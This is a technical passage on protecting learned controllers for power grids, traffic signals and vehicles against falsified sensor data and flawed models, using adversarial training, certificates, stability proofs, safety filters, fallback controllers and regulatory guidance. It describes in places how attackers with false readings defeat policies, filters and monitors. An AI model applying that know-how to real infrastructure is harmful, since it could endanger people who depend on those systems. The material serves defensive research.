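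Memory can also help a controller withstand false data. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a board with traps on it, while an attacker could report its position as one square away from the truth. The attacker repeatedly drove the agent into a trap, even though its policy was a plain table with no neural network. A policy that also used earlier readings and actions reached the target almost as well as if there had been no attacker.

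The one-variable plant from the start has the same weakness, because its rule u = −0.6y is smooth but a false offset still misleads it. A policy with memory could compare each reading with what its last command should have produced. This is a residual check, so false data that fits the plant's physics would presumably still get through.

### Penalising changes in the action

The 2020 paper proposes a smoothness penalty. For each state in a batch of training data, the method searches B(s) for the false reading that changes the action most. It then adds the size of that change, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the quantity that training minimises. The search can follow the network's gradients with some random noise, which finds a bad case but perhaps not the worst. Another method, convex relaxation, replaces the network with simpler bounds and gives an upper limit on the change.

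The justification is a theorem that limits how much return an attacker can take away:

$$\text{loss} \le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

Here R_max is the largest possible absolute reward, and D measures how far a false reading can shift the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no shift to 1 for a completely different choice. The theorem is a good reason to penalise D, but it rarely provides a usable guarantee. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front of D is 182 R_max, while any two returns differ by at most 20 R_max, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.11.

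In practice the penalty worked much better than the theorem suggests. On a simulated walking humanoid, an agent with ordinary training scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest attack. An agent trained with the penalty scored 6,624 and 6,074. An agent that was simply attacked during half of its training scored only 234, even when tested without an attack.

But a less sensitive policy is not always safer in a feedback loop. Suppose the controller of the one-variable plant applies u = −ky. A constant false offset d then moves the plant to

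$$x = -\frac{k}{k-0.1}\,d$$

which is −1.2d for k = 0.6 and −2d for k = 0.2. The penalty would favour k = 0.2, because each false reading then changes the command by only a third as much. The weaker control also corrects the plant's own instability less, however, and the final error is larger. On a plant whose deviations shrink by themselves, the smaller k would reduce the error. An engineer would have to test the trained policy in the full loop to find out which case applies.

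### Training against a learned attacker

The 2021 paper trains the policy and an attacker in alternating turns. The policy trains against a fixed attacker, then the attacker trains against the fixed policy, with the negative of the policy's reward as its own. The attacker outputs a change to the reading, which the program cuts back if it falls outside B(s). Pan and colleagues retrained a grid agent against line cuts for only the policy's first turn, with the attacker fixed.

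The table gives scores for simulated runners, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The first number is the score without an attack, and the second is the score under the most damaging of six kinds of attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117, then −660 | 5,687, then −872 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,632, then 3,028 | 4,292, then 2,511 |
| Learned attacker | 5,417, then 2,170 | 4,894, then 33 |
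| Learned attacker and memory | 5,766, then 2,485 | 5,612, then 716 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 6,157, then 4,806 | 5,359, then 3,765 |

A negative score means that the attacker made the robot run backwards. The penalty alone halved HalfCheetah's normal score, while all three methods combined reduced it by 13% and Ant's by 6%. With memory but no learned attacker in training, both robots still ran backwards under attack, with HalfCheetah scoring −886 and Ant −513.

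How robustness training affects performance without an attack depends on the task. The humanoid did better with the penalty even when nobody attacked it, and Pan and colleagues' grid agent also improved after adversarial training. I don't expect either result to carry over to another plant, so an operator would need to measure the effect in its own simulator.

These scores also depend on the attacks the researchers tried. On another simulated robot, Walker2d, the agent with the smoothness penalty scored at least 3,668 under five existing kinds of attack. The learned attacker, which trained against that agent, reduced its score to 2,908.

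Alternating training has a similar problem, because the policy may adapt to the type of attacker it meets. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compared two agents trained against different types of attacker, and each did better than the other against the type it had trained with. The paper also notes that training the attacker could be a computational bottleneck.

Haider and colleagues' 2026 moving target defence was also trained against a learned attacker, but after retraining, the attacker did far more damage than the original attacks.

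### Combining several defences

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that an attack which deceives one will not deceive the others. They could be separate policies that vote on each action, or separate defences around a single policy. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, put three filters in front of one learned driving policy and averaged their outputs:

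- The first filter adds a little random noise to the 25 numbers that the policy observes, to break up a carefully calculated attack.
- The second is an autoencoder, a neural network trained on normal observations to reconstruct its input.
- The third uses principal component analysis, which keeps the main patterns in normal observations and discards the rest.

The attack changed each input slightly, using the policy's gradients to estimate the most harmful direction. Mohan and colleagues simulated 100 episodes of motorway driving and 100 of merging.

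| Condition | Motorway: reward and collision rate | Merging: reward and collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filters | 30.63, 0.03 | 11.93, 0.01 |
| Attack, no filters | 5.87, 0.50 | 2.90, 0.69 |
| Attack, best single filter by reward | 7.15, 0.26 | 8.07, 0.39 |
| Attack, all three averaged | 18.38, 0.09 | 11.49, 0.02 |

The average did far better than any one filter. But the attacker calculated the false readings for the policy without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation, and Mohan and colleagues left stronger attacks to future work. They also give no results for the filters without an attack, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the filters worsen normal driving.

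The noise filter removes nothing from the reading, so whatever the attack, a third of a false signal would remain in the average even if the other two filters removed it completely. Filters trained on normal observations would also probably let through false data that looks normal, such as a plausible queue of cars. Mohan and colleagues mention earlier work by Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2021) on using ensembles to detect attacks on learned traffic signals.

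### Certificates for single decisions

Each of these defences has been shown to work only against the attacks it was tested on. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including those nobody has invented yet.

Suppose a controller values its two available actions at 10 and 9, and each value changes by at most 2 per unit of error in the input. With an error of size ε, the first value is at least 10 − 2ε and the second at most 9 + 2ε. The first action stays ahead as long as

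$$10 - 2\varepsilon > 9 + 2\varepsilon, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon < 0.25$$

At an error of 0.2, for example, the values are at worst 9.6 and 9.4. The controller can calculate this from the reading it has, even if that reading is false. If the true state is within 0.25 of the reading, an accurate reading would have led to the same decision.

The hard part is finding the "at most 2", because a neural network does not come with such a limit. *CROP*, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), creates one by smoothing. The controller adds random noise of standard deviation σ to its reading many times and averages the values that the network gives each action. The averages cannot change quickly, because nearby readings produce largely the same noisy samples. If all values lie between V_min and V_max, the decision cannot change for errors up to

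$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Q_1 - V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Q_2 - V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two highest averages and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With averages of 10 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 20, the limit is 0.06 for σ = 1 and 0.25 for σ = 4. But more noise also blurs the difference between the actions. If the second average rose to 9.8 at σ = 4, the limit would fall to 0.05.

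A controller must still act when a certificate like this shows that its decision is fragile. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a rule for choosing an action in that case, and Everett, Lütjens and How developed it further in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The controller considers every true state that could have produced the reading. It passes the range of each input through the network layer by layer to calculate a guaranteed minimum value for each action, then picks the action with the highest minimum.

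Suppose again that the two actions have values of 10 and 9, but the first value can change by up to 2 per unit of error and the second by only 0.5. If the error could be as large as 1, the guaranteed minimums are 8 and 8.5, so the controller picks the second action, while an ordinary policy would pick the first. Calculating the exact minimum is too slow for many real-time uses, so the method uses a lower figure that is quick to compute. This can make the controller more cautious than necessary.

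The share of decisions that a certificate covers varies widely. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments on Atari games, the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by 1/255 of its range. With the smoothness penalty and convex relaxation, the certificate covered every decision in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, though the normal score in Freeway fell from 34 to 30. The lack of a certificate does not show that a policy is weak, since the version trained by gradient search had no certified decisions in Pong but kept a perfect score under the attacks tested.

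A certified decision can still be a bad one, because the certificate relies on the neural network's estimates of each action's value. If the network overestimates a poor action, the controller may choose it and the certificate will still hold. Showing that the plant stays stable requires a separate proof about the plant.

### Certificates for the total return

If every decision in a run has a certificate, an attack cannot change the return either. But if even one decision lacks a certificate, the plant may follow a quite different course, and this argument gives no useful limit on the return. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) instead certify the return directly, so some decisions may change under attack as long as the return stays high enough. In Pong, for instance, a wrong move matters much less when the ball is far from the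 paddle.

The policy adds fresh random noise of standard deviation σ to every reading. The attacker has a budget B for the whole run, equal to the square root of the sum of all squared errors, and can decide how to spend it while watching the run. Suppose the return exceeds some target with probability p when there is no attack. Then, in the form that Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) give in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, the probability under attack is at least

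$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

For p = 95%, the guarantee is 74% if B equals σ and 36% if B is twice σ. A key step in the proof shows that no attacker can do more damage than one who spends the entire budget on a single input at the first step. On Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average scores were higher than those of undefended agents under an actual attack.

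The budget is a serious limitation for a controller that runs continuously. In the one-variable plant, a false offset of 10 that lasts ten steps uses a budget of 10√10, or about 32. Guaranteeing 74% against it would require noise with σ of about 32. With u = −0.6y, that noise alone would give the plant's deviation a standard deviation of about 22, while the safe band is only ±10. The noise would do more damage than the attack, and the 95% figure would no longer hold.

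Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off across existing methods. The guaranteed return is well below what the same agent achieves without noise, and it quickly drops to zero as the budget grows. They propose widening the gap between the two best actions during training. One network learns the task in the usual way, and a second learns to imitate its choices, with a penalty when the second network's best action leads the next by less than a set margin. In the worked example, widening the gap from 1 to 2 would double the certified error from 0.25 to 0.5. In the experiments, the method's guaranteed return was up to twice that of earlier methods.

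Training a policy to avoid risk can also raise the guarantee. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained agents on an objective that is approximately

$$\text{average return} + \frac{\beta}{2} \times \text{variance of return}$$

with a negative β. If the average is 100, the variance 400 and β = −0.05, the result is 90. Agents trained this way generally had higher guaranteed returns than agents trained on the average alone, especially for large budgets. But beyond a certain point, making β more negative lowered the guarantee, because the agents became too cautious to earn much. Li and colleagues tested this on pole balancing, a simulated lunar landing and a problem of when to replace a machine.

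An attacker cannot defeat a valid certificate by adapting to it, but can launch an attack that exceeds the limits it assumes. The protection it offers therefore depends on whether those limits reflect what a real attacker can do.

### Large errors in a few inputs

Most of these methods assume small errors that may affect every input. Someone who hijacks a traffic detector controls only one or two inputs but has no reason to keep the changes small.

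The learned signal controller in Cologne has 16 inputs, and its attacker could add up to 20 false vehicles to each of two queues. Suppose that the inputs are scaled so that a queue of 40 vehicles equals 1, and that a certificate covers errors with a Euclidean length of up to 0.25. The certificate would not cover the addition of 20 vehicles to both queues, which gives an error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. It would cover a change of 0.06 to all 16 inputs, which has a length of 0.24, although few attackers could make that change.

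The usual reply is that the designer should restrict the adversary to physically possible changes. The formal problem already allows this, because B(s) can be any set of false states. For the Cologne attacker, B(s) would contain the true state with up to 20 vehicles added to either queue and nothing else changed. Everett and colleagues' method accepts a separate error limit for each input, including zero for an input the attacker cannot reach. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Mu and colleagues that can certify returns against attacks on a limited number of inputs.

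This makes the assumptions more realistic, but the problem is still hard. If 20 vehicles are waiting, the signal should usually respond. A certificate that its decision stays the same whether the queue is 0 or 20 would mean that the signal ignores its queue detector. For errors this large, a designer can certify an acceptable return instead of an unchanged decision, or give the policy a second source of information, such as an independent detector. On a grid, B(s) would also have to include large false readings that agree with one another, since a residual check cannot rule them out.

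Pan and colleagues' adversarial training on a simulated grid only partly tests this defence against false data, because their restricted attacker cut lines and left the readings accurate. At the Cologne intersection, Saleh and colleagues found that realistic restrictions greatly weakened an attacker who knew the policy's weights. Their study tested the attack; a controller trained against the restricted attacker might do better, or might only learn to distrust readings from one approach to the intersection. The certificates above come from tests on games, simple control tasks and simulated driving, where the researchers chose the error limits themselves. Certifying a controller for a working traffic signal or substation would first require establishing which readings an intruder could change and by how much.

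## Stability proofs and safety filters for learned control, since 2020

Control engineers usually want to know whether a plant will return to its target after a disturbance and stay within its limits on the way, which certificates for single decisions do not establish. Since 2020, researchers have tried to guarantee this behaviour for learned controllers on power grids. Some restrict the form of the policy so that training can only produce policies that keep the plant stable. Others let the policy propose any action and check each one before it reaches the plant.

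*Stability-constrained Learning*, a project page from a UC San Diego research group, points out that training covers only a finite number of runs. A controller can therefore score well on all of them and still make the plant oscillate in service.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of the plant a number that behaves like stored energy. The number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the plant reaches the target. If an engineer can find such a function, it proves that the plant will settle, without simulating every possible disturbance.

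For the one-variable plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), the function x² works. Under the rule u = −0.6x, the deviation halves at each step, so x² falls to a quarter. Under u = −2.5x, the plant overshoots to −1.4x and x² almost doubles. In general, x² falls at every step if

$$0.1 < \frac{-u}{x} < 2.1$$

A command weaker than the lower limit cannot overcome the plant's 10% growth, and one stronger than the upper limit overshoots, leaving the plant further out on the other side.

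The rule can be a curve instead of a straight line. A neural network could respond weakly to small deviations and strongly to large ones, and the plant is stable as long as the network's curve stays between the two limits. The designer can therefore build a network that cannot leave this range and train it to find the best curve inside it.

### Frequency

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, did this for inverters, the electronic devices that connect batteries and solar farms to the grid. An inverter can respond to a change in frequency in almost any way, but engineers usually program it to imitate a conventional generator by responding in proportion to the deviation, which they call linear droop.

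The Lyapunov function in this case resembles the grid's actual energy. It adds the kinetic energy of the generators, relative to the frequency at which they will settle, to the energy stored in the angle differences between them, plus a small correction. Each inverter measures only the frequency at its own location, ω, and reduces its power output by u. Leaving out the correction, the controllers change the total energy at the rate

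$$-\sum_i (\omega_i - \omega^*)\,\bigl(u_i(\omega_i) - u_i(\omega^*)\bigr)$$

where ω* is the frequency at which the grid settles. If u always rises with frequency, the two brackets have the same sign, so the controllers can only remove energy. The condition on each controller is therefore that its response rises with the frequency deviation. The design also makes the response zero when the deviation is zero.

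The proof holds for a grid of any size and almost any electrical properties, as long as the angle difference across every line stays below 90 degrees. The designer does not need to know the grid's layout, which matters because learned controllers often do worse after a line goes out of service. The proof assumes a simplified grid with constant voltages and no power losses in the lines.

To build a network that meets the condition, Cui, Jiang and Zhang join straight pieces that all slope upwards. The function

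$$u = 2\max(\omega, 0) + 3\max(\omega - 0.1, 0)$$

has a slope of 2 up to a deviation of 0.1 Hz and a slope of 5 above it. Training adjusts the slopes and the points where they change, but the program never lets a slope become negative. With enough pieces, such a network can approximate any rising curve through zero.

The researchers tested the restricted network on a simulated 39-node grid with ten generators, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. The training loss combined the largest frequency deviation with control effort. Averaged over different starting conditions, the restricted network's loss was about 11% lower than that of the best linear droop controller. When load suddenly increased, the two allowed similar frequency deviations, but the learned controller used much less effort. An unrestricted network also seemed to train successfully in runs that each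 covered only two seconds of simulated time, but it caused large oscillations in the simulated grid.

### Voltage

Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, applied the same idea to voltage on local grids. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended it to controllers that act at fixed intervals, as real ones do. Each controller reads its own voltage v and decides how much to change its reactive power, u. It does nothing while the voltage is within 5% of nominal. Outside that band, the condition is

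$$-\frac{2}{\Delta T}X^{-1} \prec \frac{\partial u}{\partial v} \prec 0$$

where ΔT is the time between actions and the matrix X describes how strongly reactive power at each point affects voltage at every other. The right-hand side requires a higher voltage always to produce a lower command. The left-hand side stops the controllers from overshooting in a single interval. For one controller with X = 0.5 and an interval of 1, the response must have a slope between 0 and 4.

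A shorter interval between control actions raises the upper limit. Feng and colleagues calculate that controllers at every node of their 13-node grid meet the limit if they all act more than 0.82 times a second, and real inverters act thousands of times a second. But the proof assumes that every reading is current. In the one-controller example with a straight-line response, the limit falls from 4 to 2 if readings arrive one step late, and to about 1.2 if they arrive two steps late. An attacker who delays readings could therefore destabilise a controller that satisfies the theorem.

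Feng and colleagues simulated 500 cases on each of four test grids, starting with voltages 5% to 15% away from nominal. They compared the restricted policy with a linear rule with a trained slope and the same learning method without the restriction. The last three columns show the average number of steps each took to bring voltages back within limits.

| Test grid | Cases where unrestricted policy failed | Linear rule | Restricted policy | Unrestricted policy, successes only |
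|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 nodes, single-phase | about 4% | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 123 nodes, single-phase | about 63% | 41.3 | 32.4 | 29.1 |
| 13 nodes, three-phase | 66% | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| 123 nodes, three-phase | 57% | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 |

The restricted policy succeeded every time, but it was slower than the unrestricted policy was when it worked. Feng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and flexibility. The last column may exaggerate the trade-off, because the unrestricted policy could have succeeded in the easier cases. The first row is the fairest comparison because only about 4% of cases are missing, and there the restriction roughly doubled the recovery time.

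On the first grid, Feng and colleagues also tested a central controller that planned 30 steps ahead with an approximate model. With it, the grid recovered about as fast as with the restricted policy, but each decision took 450 milliseconds instead of 0.4.

The guarantee applies only to the nodes that have controllers (14 nodes on the 123-node grids). It ensures that voltages will eventually return to the permitted range, but not by any set time.

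The stability proof still holds when readings are false, but it can become almost useless. If an attacker lowers the voltage reading by 12% of nominal, the loop remains stable but can settle at a reading of 95% of nominal while the true voltage is 107%, which is outside its limits.

### Vehicles and generators under one proof

Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems*, noticed that generators on a grid and vehicles in a platoon pose the same problem. The generators must reach a common frequency and the vehicles a common speed, and each one influences its neighbours. Their stability proof relies on passivity, which means that a component can store or lose energy but cannot create it. If every node is passive and every learned response rises with its input, the network settles regardless of the nodes' other details.

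The controllers have a second learned part that responds to accumulated past error, so they can return the network to exactly the chosen speed or frequency. The earlier frequency controllers could leave a small offset. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) extends this design to systems in which each controller has several inputs and outputs.

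In one experiment, a simulated platoon of 20 vehicles, each with its own preferred speed, had to settle at 5.2 metres per second. Across the platoon and grid experiments, the learned controllers reduced the penalty accumulated in reaching the target by at least 30% compared with the best linear controllers. Unrestricted neural networks often became unstable.

A stable platoon can still crash. The theorem guarantees that the vehicles will end up at the same speed, but it sets no minimum distance between them before then. Training penalised small gaps but did not rule them out. Guaranteeing that the plant stays within its limits at every step requires a different kind of proof or a separate check.

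### A policy trained under false commands

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks*, combined a Lyapunov function with training under attack. Their attacker adds false data to the commands on the way to the actuators and leaves the sensors alone. The method is an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses commands and another, the critic, estimates the future cost. Here the critic also serves as the Lyapunov function L. Training pushes the policy to satisfy, on average,

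$$L(t+1) - L(t) + \beta\,C(t) < 0$$

where C is the squared distance between the plant and a simulated copy that nobody is attacking, and β is a small positive number. If L is 10, C is 4 and β is 0.1, then L has to fall below 9.6 at the next step.

The guarantee is weaker than the ones for frequency and voltage, where the network's design rules out unsuitable forms. This guarantee holds only if training has found a function that meets the condition. The program checks the condition on samples, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can fail in situations it did not encounter in training.

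The tests used a simulated satellite and a simulated robot arm, not a grid. On the satellite, the learned policy coped better than a conventional controller with random constant attacks, time-varying attacks and attacks that depended on the satellite's angles. The comparison favours learning, however, because the conventional controller had no term for accumulated error, which engineers routinely add to remove constant offsets. Without that term, a constant attack at the maximum strength of 5 would leave an error of 5/45 radians, or about 6 degrees, because the controller's gain was 45. Adding the term would have removed that error without any learning.

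The policy can correct for false commands because their effect on the plant appears in the sensor readings. A covert attack also removes that effect from the readings, so the policy would not correct for it.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the actuators. It predicts the effect of each proposed action and replaces any that would push the plant past a limit, so the designer does not have to understand or restrict the policy.

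Take the one-variable plant again, with the limit x ≤ 1. The filter accepts a command if

$$1.1y + u \le 1$$

where y is the sensor reading, and otherwise uses the largest command that satisfies this. With an accurate sensor, x never exceeds 1, even if the policy always tries to push it higher.

If the sensor reads 0.3 too low when x is at its limit of 1, the reading is 0.7 and the filter allows a command of up to 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. The plant then moves to 1.1 + 0.23 = 1.33. If the policy keeps issuing the largest allowed command, x stays at 1.33 for as long as the sensor error lasts, while the display shows 1.03.

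A margin solves this. An error of 0.3 in the reading becomes 0.33 at the next step, so the filter should require

$$1.1y + u \le 0.67$$

The reading of 0.7 now leads to a command of −0.10 at most, and x stays at 1. The limit holds for any false reading an attacker chooses, as long as the error never exceeds 0.3. If the attacker can shift the reading by 0.5, x can reach 0.67 + 0.55 = 1.22.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, developed a general version of this margin and tested it on a simulated Segway. A control barrier function, h, measures how far the plant is from its limit. In the example, h = 1 − x. A common form of the rule is

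$$h(t+1) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(t)$$

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, this is the simple filter above. At α = 0.2, the plant may use up only a fifth of its remaining distance in one step, so from x = 0.5 it can go no further than 0.6. A Lyapunov function draws the plant towards a target, while a barrier function only keeps it on the right side of a limit.

With several actuators, a safety filter can correct an unsafe action in many ways. One is to project it onto the nearest safe action. If two batteries may together discharge at most 60 MW and the policy proposes 50 and 30, the projection is 40 and 20. Shielding suits a policy that chooses from a list of actions. It removes the unsafe ones and lets the policy choose among the rest.

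*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) distinguishes hard limits, which must hold at every moment, from soft limits, which cap the total amount of violation. In the voltage-control studies it lists, projection and similar safety layers are the most common way to enforce hard limits. *SAVER* (2021) uses such a layer to try to keep voltages safe during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, 2021) describes a barrier-function method for emergencies in which a grid must disconnect customers to prevent voltage collapse. The conventional scheme tends to disconnect far more customers than necessary.

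A filter also works only if a safe action is available. Suppose the strongest downward command in the one-variable plant is −0.1, which is just enough to hold x at 1. If a false reading has already let x reach 1.33, the lowest next value the filter can achieve is 1.463 − 0.1 = 1.363, and the deviation keeps growing even after the sensor recovers. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* notes the same problem on grids, where a severe enough attack can leave no action that satisfies every limit.

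### Filters on roads

Some simple safety filters already run on real roads. On Interstate 24 in Tennessee, a shield of rules restricts the speed limits that a learned policy can set. At intersections, a separate unit checks the output of any signal controller to prevent conflicting green lights.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested a barrier-function filter on a full-size truck. The controller was designed by hand, but this kind of filter does not depend on how the controller was made. The truck's brakes and engine did not respond quite as the model assumed, which weakened the safety guarantee. The team measured the difference and added a margin to match, which restored safety without sacrificing performance.

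At an intersection, a safety filter can enforce some useful limits without traffic sensors. For example, it needs only a clock to ensure that no approach waits more than 90 seconds for a green light. An attacker who reports false queues could still waste green time, but could not keep the other approaches at red indefinitely. If a limit depends only on something an attacker cannot easily falsify, the filter does not need an estimate of how far the attacker might distort the sensor data.

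### Simplex and the fallback controller

Simplex is an older design for using a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha, who helped develop it, described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complicated controller runs the plant in normal conditions, while a much simpler, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches control to the simple one before the plant reaches a state from which it could not recover. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

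A filter corrects single actions, while Simplex replaces the whole controller for a time. The important step is to work out when to switch. Suppose commands to the one-variable plant can be no larger than 0.5 in either direction. At x = 5, natural growth adds 0.5 per step, which the strongest command can just cancel, so anything beyond 5 is lost. The learned controller might add 0.5 at the worst moment. The monitor therefore has to switch before

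$$1.1x + 0.5 = 5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x \approx 4.09$$

A common objection is that the monitor and the fallback often use the same sensors as the learned controller. If the sensor reads 0.3 too low, the monitor switches when the true deviation is 4.39, and one more bad command takes it to 5.33 before the fallback takes over. The fallback cannot recover the plant from that deviation.

A margin on the switching point also helps here if the designer can bound the error. It is better to give the fallback its own source of information, such as the local frequency measurement used by a power plant's governor, or to choose a fallback that needs no readings, such as a fixed traffic schedule.

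The monitor and the fallback should also run on separate hardware from the main controller, so that an attacker who rewrites the controller's program, as in the 2026 US campaign, does not automatically disable them.

### Model error and caution

Every proof and filter uses a model of the plant, and the model may be wrong. If the true growth factor in the filter example is 1.2 instead of 1.1, the simple filter lets x settle at 1.11 even with a perfect sensor. Tightening the requirement to 1.1y + u ≤ 0.9 keeps x within the limit again.

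The proofs for frequency and voltage are less exposed to this kind of error because they require a response in the right direction, which does not depend on exact numbers. The upper limit on the voltage response depends on the grid, but controllers that act quickly have plenty of room below it. Simplifications in the equations are a more serious concern. Both groups tested their controllers on fuller models and saw no instability, which is good evidence that the controllers would be stable on the real grid but does not prove it.

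Margins also add up. To cover both a sensor error of 0.3 and the wrong growth factor, the filter has to require 1.1y + u ≤ 0.57. When the sensor and model are accurate, this lets the plant use only 57% of the distance to its limit. A learned controller restricted this much may perform no better than a conventional one, which would remove the reason for training it.

The voltage results suggest that the drawbacks of the restriction are often tolerable, since the learned policy still recovered 16 to 30% faster than the linear rule. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) shows that controllers that exchange data can be less cautious, because together they can meet a weaker condition than each would have to meet alone. As such a condition is usually defined, one controller may move in the wrong direction if the others more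 than compensate.

The group's stability may then depend on messages that an attacker can block or falsify, so an operator would have to weigh the faster response against that risk.

### What formal verification can handle

When a designer cannot restrict the network, or wants to check an existing policy, formal verification software can check the policy. The software divides the possible states into small boxes. For each box, it calculates bounds on the network's output and the plant's next state, and tests whether the Lyapunov function must decrease. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it divides the box again.

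With ten divisions per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of boxes by ten, so two variables give 100 boxes and six give a million. The simplified model of the 39-node grid, with an angle and a frequency for each of its ten generators, has about 20 variables and would give 10²⁰ boxes. Checking them at a million boxes per second would take about three million years. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by dividing only where they have to, but the number of boxes still grows with the number of variables.

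Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained and verified neural controllers for systems such as a pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They also verified controllers together with a learned estimator that infers the state from incomplete sensor readings. This is closer to practice, since few real controllers receive measurements of the full state. The proof assumes that the readings follow the sensor model, so it does not cover an attacker who replaces them.

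In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) verified neural controllers for continuous-time systems up to 10,000 times faster than an established general-purpose solver. Their training method also enlarged the set of starting states from which the controller provably recovers, in some cases by a factor of more than 100,000.

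The program can also save work by checking only the boundary of a region. If the plant cannot cross the boundary outwards, it stays inside, so the interior does not need checking. UC San Diego's page describes a method that certifies a whole boundary from sampled points. However, the boundary has only one dimension fewer than the region, so checking it is still difficult for large enough systems.

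These test plants are far smaller than a transmission grid, which has thousands of nodes, lines that switch in and out, and protective devices that can abruptly change its behaviour. A result verified for one grid layout would not necessarily hold for another. The frequency stability proof by Cui, Jiang and Zhang applies to grids of any size because it uses the physics of the grid to reduce stability to a simple condition on each local controller. But it does not cover policies that combine readings from many places or choose which lines to open.

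## What governments and operators require before AI may control infrastructure, 2023 to 2026

The security standards for the North American grid apply to a learned controller much as they do to any other software. They do not require a stability proof, a certificate or a safety filter. Government advice on AI in control systems is stricter, but operators do not have to follow it.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

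In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart CISA published guidelines on designing, deploying and maintaining AI systems securely. Those applied to AI in general. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies the same approach to machines that control physical processes. CISA wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Its scope includes reinforcement learning, and it has four principles:

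1. Understand AI. Staff should know how it can fail and keep the skills to run the plant without it.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. An operator should first ask whether an established method would do the job.
3. Establish governance and assurance frameworks. The operator should settle who is responsible for what, and test the system before relying on it.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. Staff should monitor the AI and be able to bypass or replace it.

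The agencies advise operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing safety and the risk that AI will respond too slowly. They don't advise a ban, and clearly expect some AI to act directly on equipment. They warn that problems can then escalate before operators notice, and recommend safety thresholds or a second source of sensor data so that staff know when to step in.

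Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch. Manual control depends on staff who have the skills for it, as in 2015, when Ukrainian staff closed breakers by hand.

Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, then move to realistic systems that include physical hardware, and only then to the working plant.

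The firmest wording is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it is unreliable and can invent false information. It is unclear whether "AI such as" includes learned policies, which produce no text but can still be badly wrong.

None of this is binding. The disclaimer makes every action under the guidance voluntary and leaves existing legal duties as they were.

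The guidance from CISA and its partners also suits prediction better than control. Its worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. A learned controller needs such a route to send commands to the plant every few seconds. They recommend that operators consider adversarial inputs and poisoned training data, but do not specify how large a false reading a controller should withstand.

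### What binding rules cover

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for companies that run the North American transmission grid and its larger power plants. The standards classify computer systems as low, medium or high impact. Most systems are low impact and face fewer requirements, according to FERC, the US federal energy regulator. FERC also describes the standards as results-based, meaning they do not prescribe a technology or method.

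A learned controller in a major control centre would therefore need the same access controls as other important software. Those controls would help protect the file that holds its policy, but no CIP standard requires anyone to test how the policy responds to false readings.

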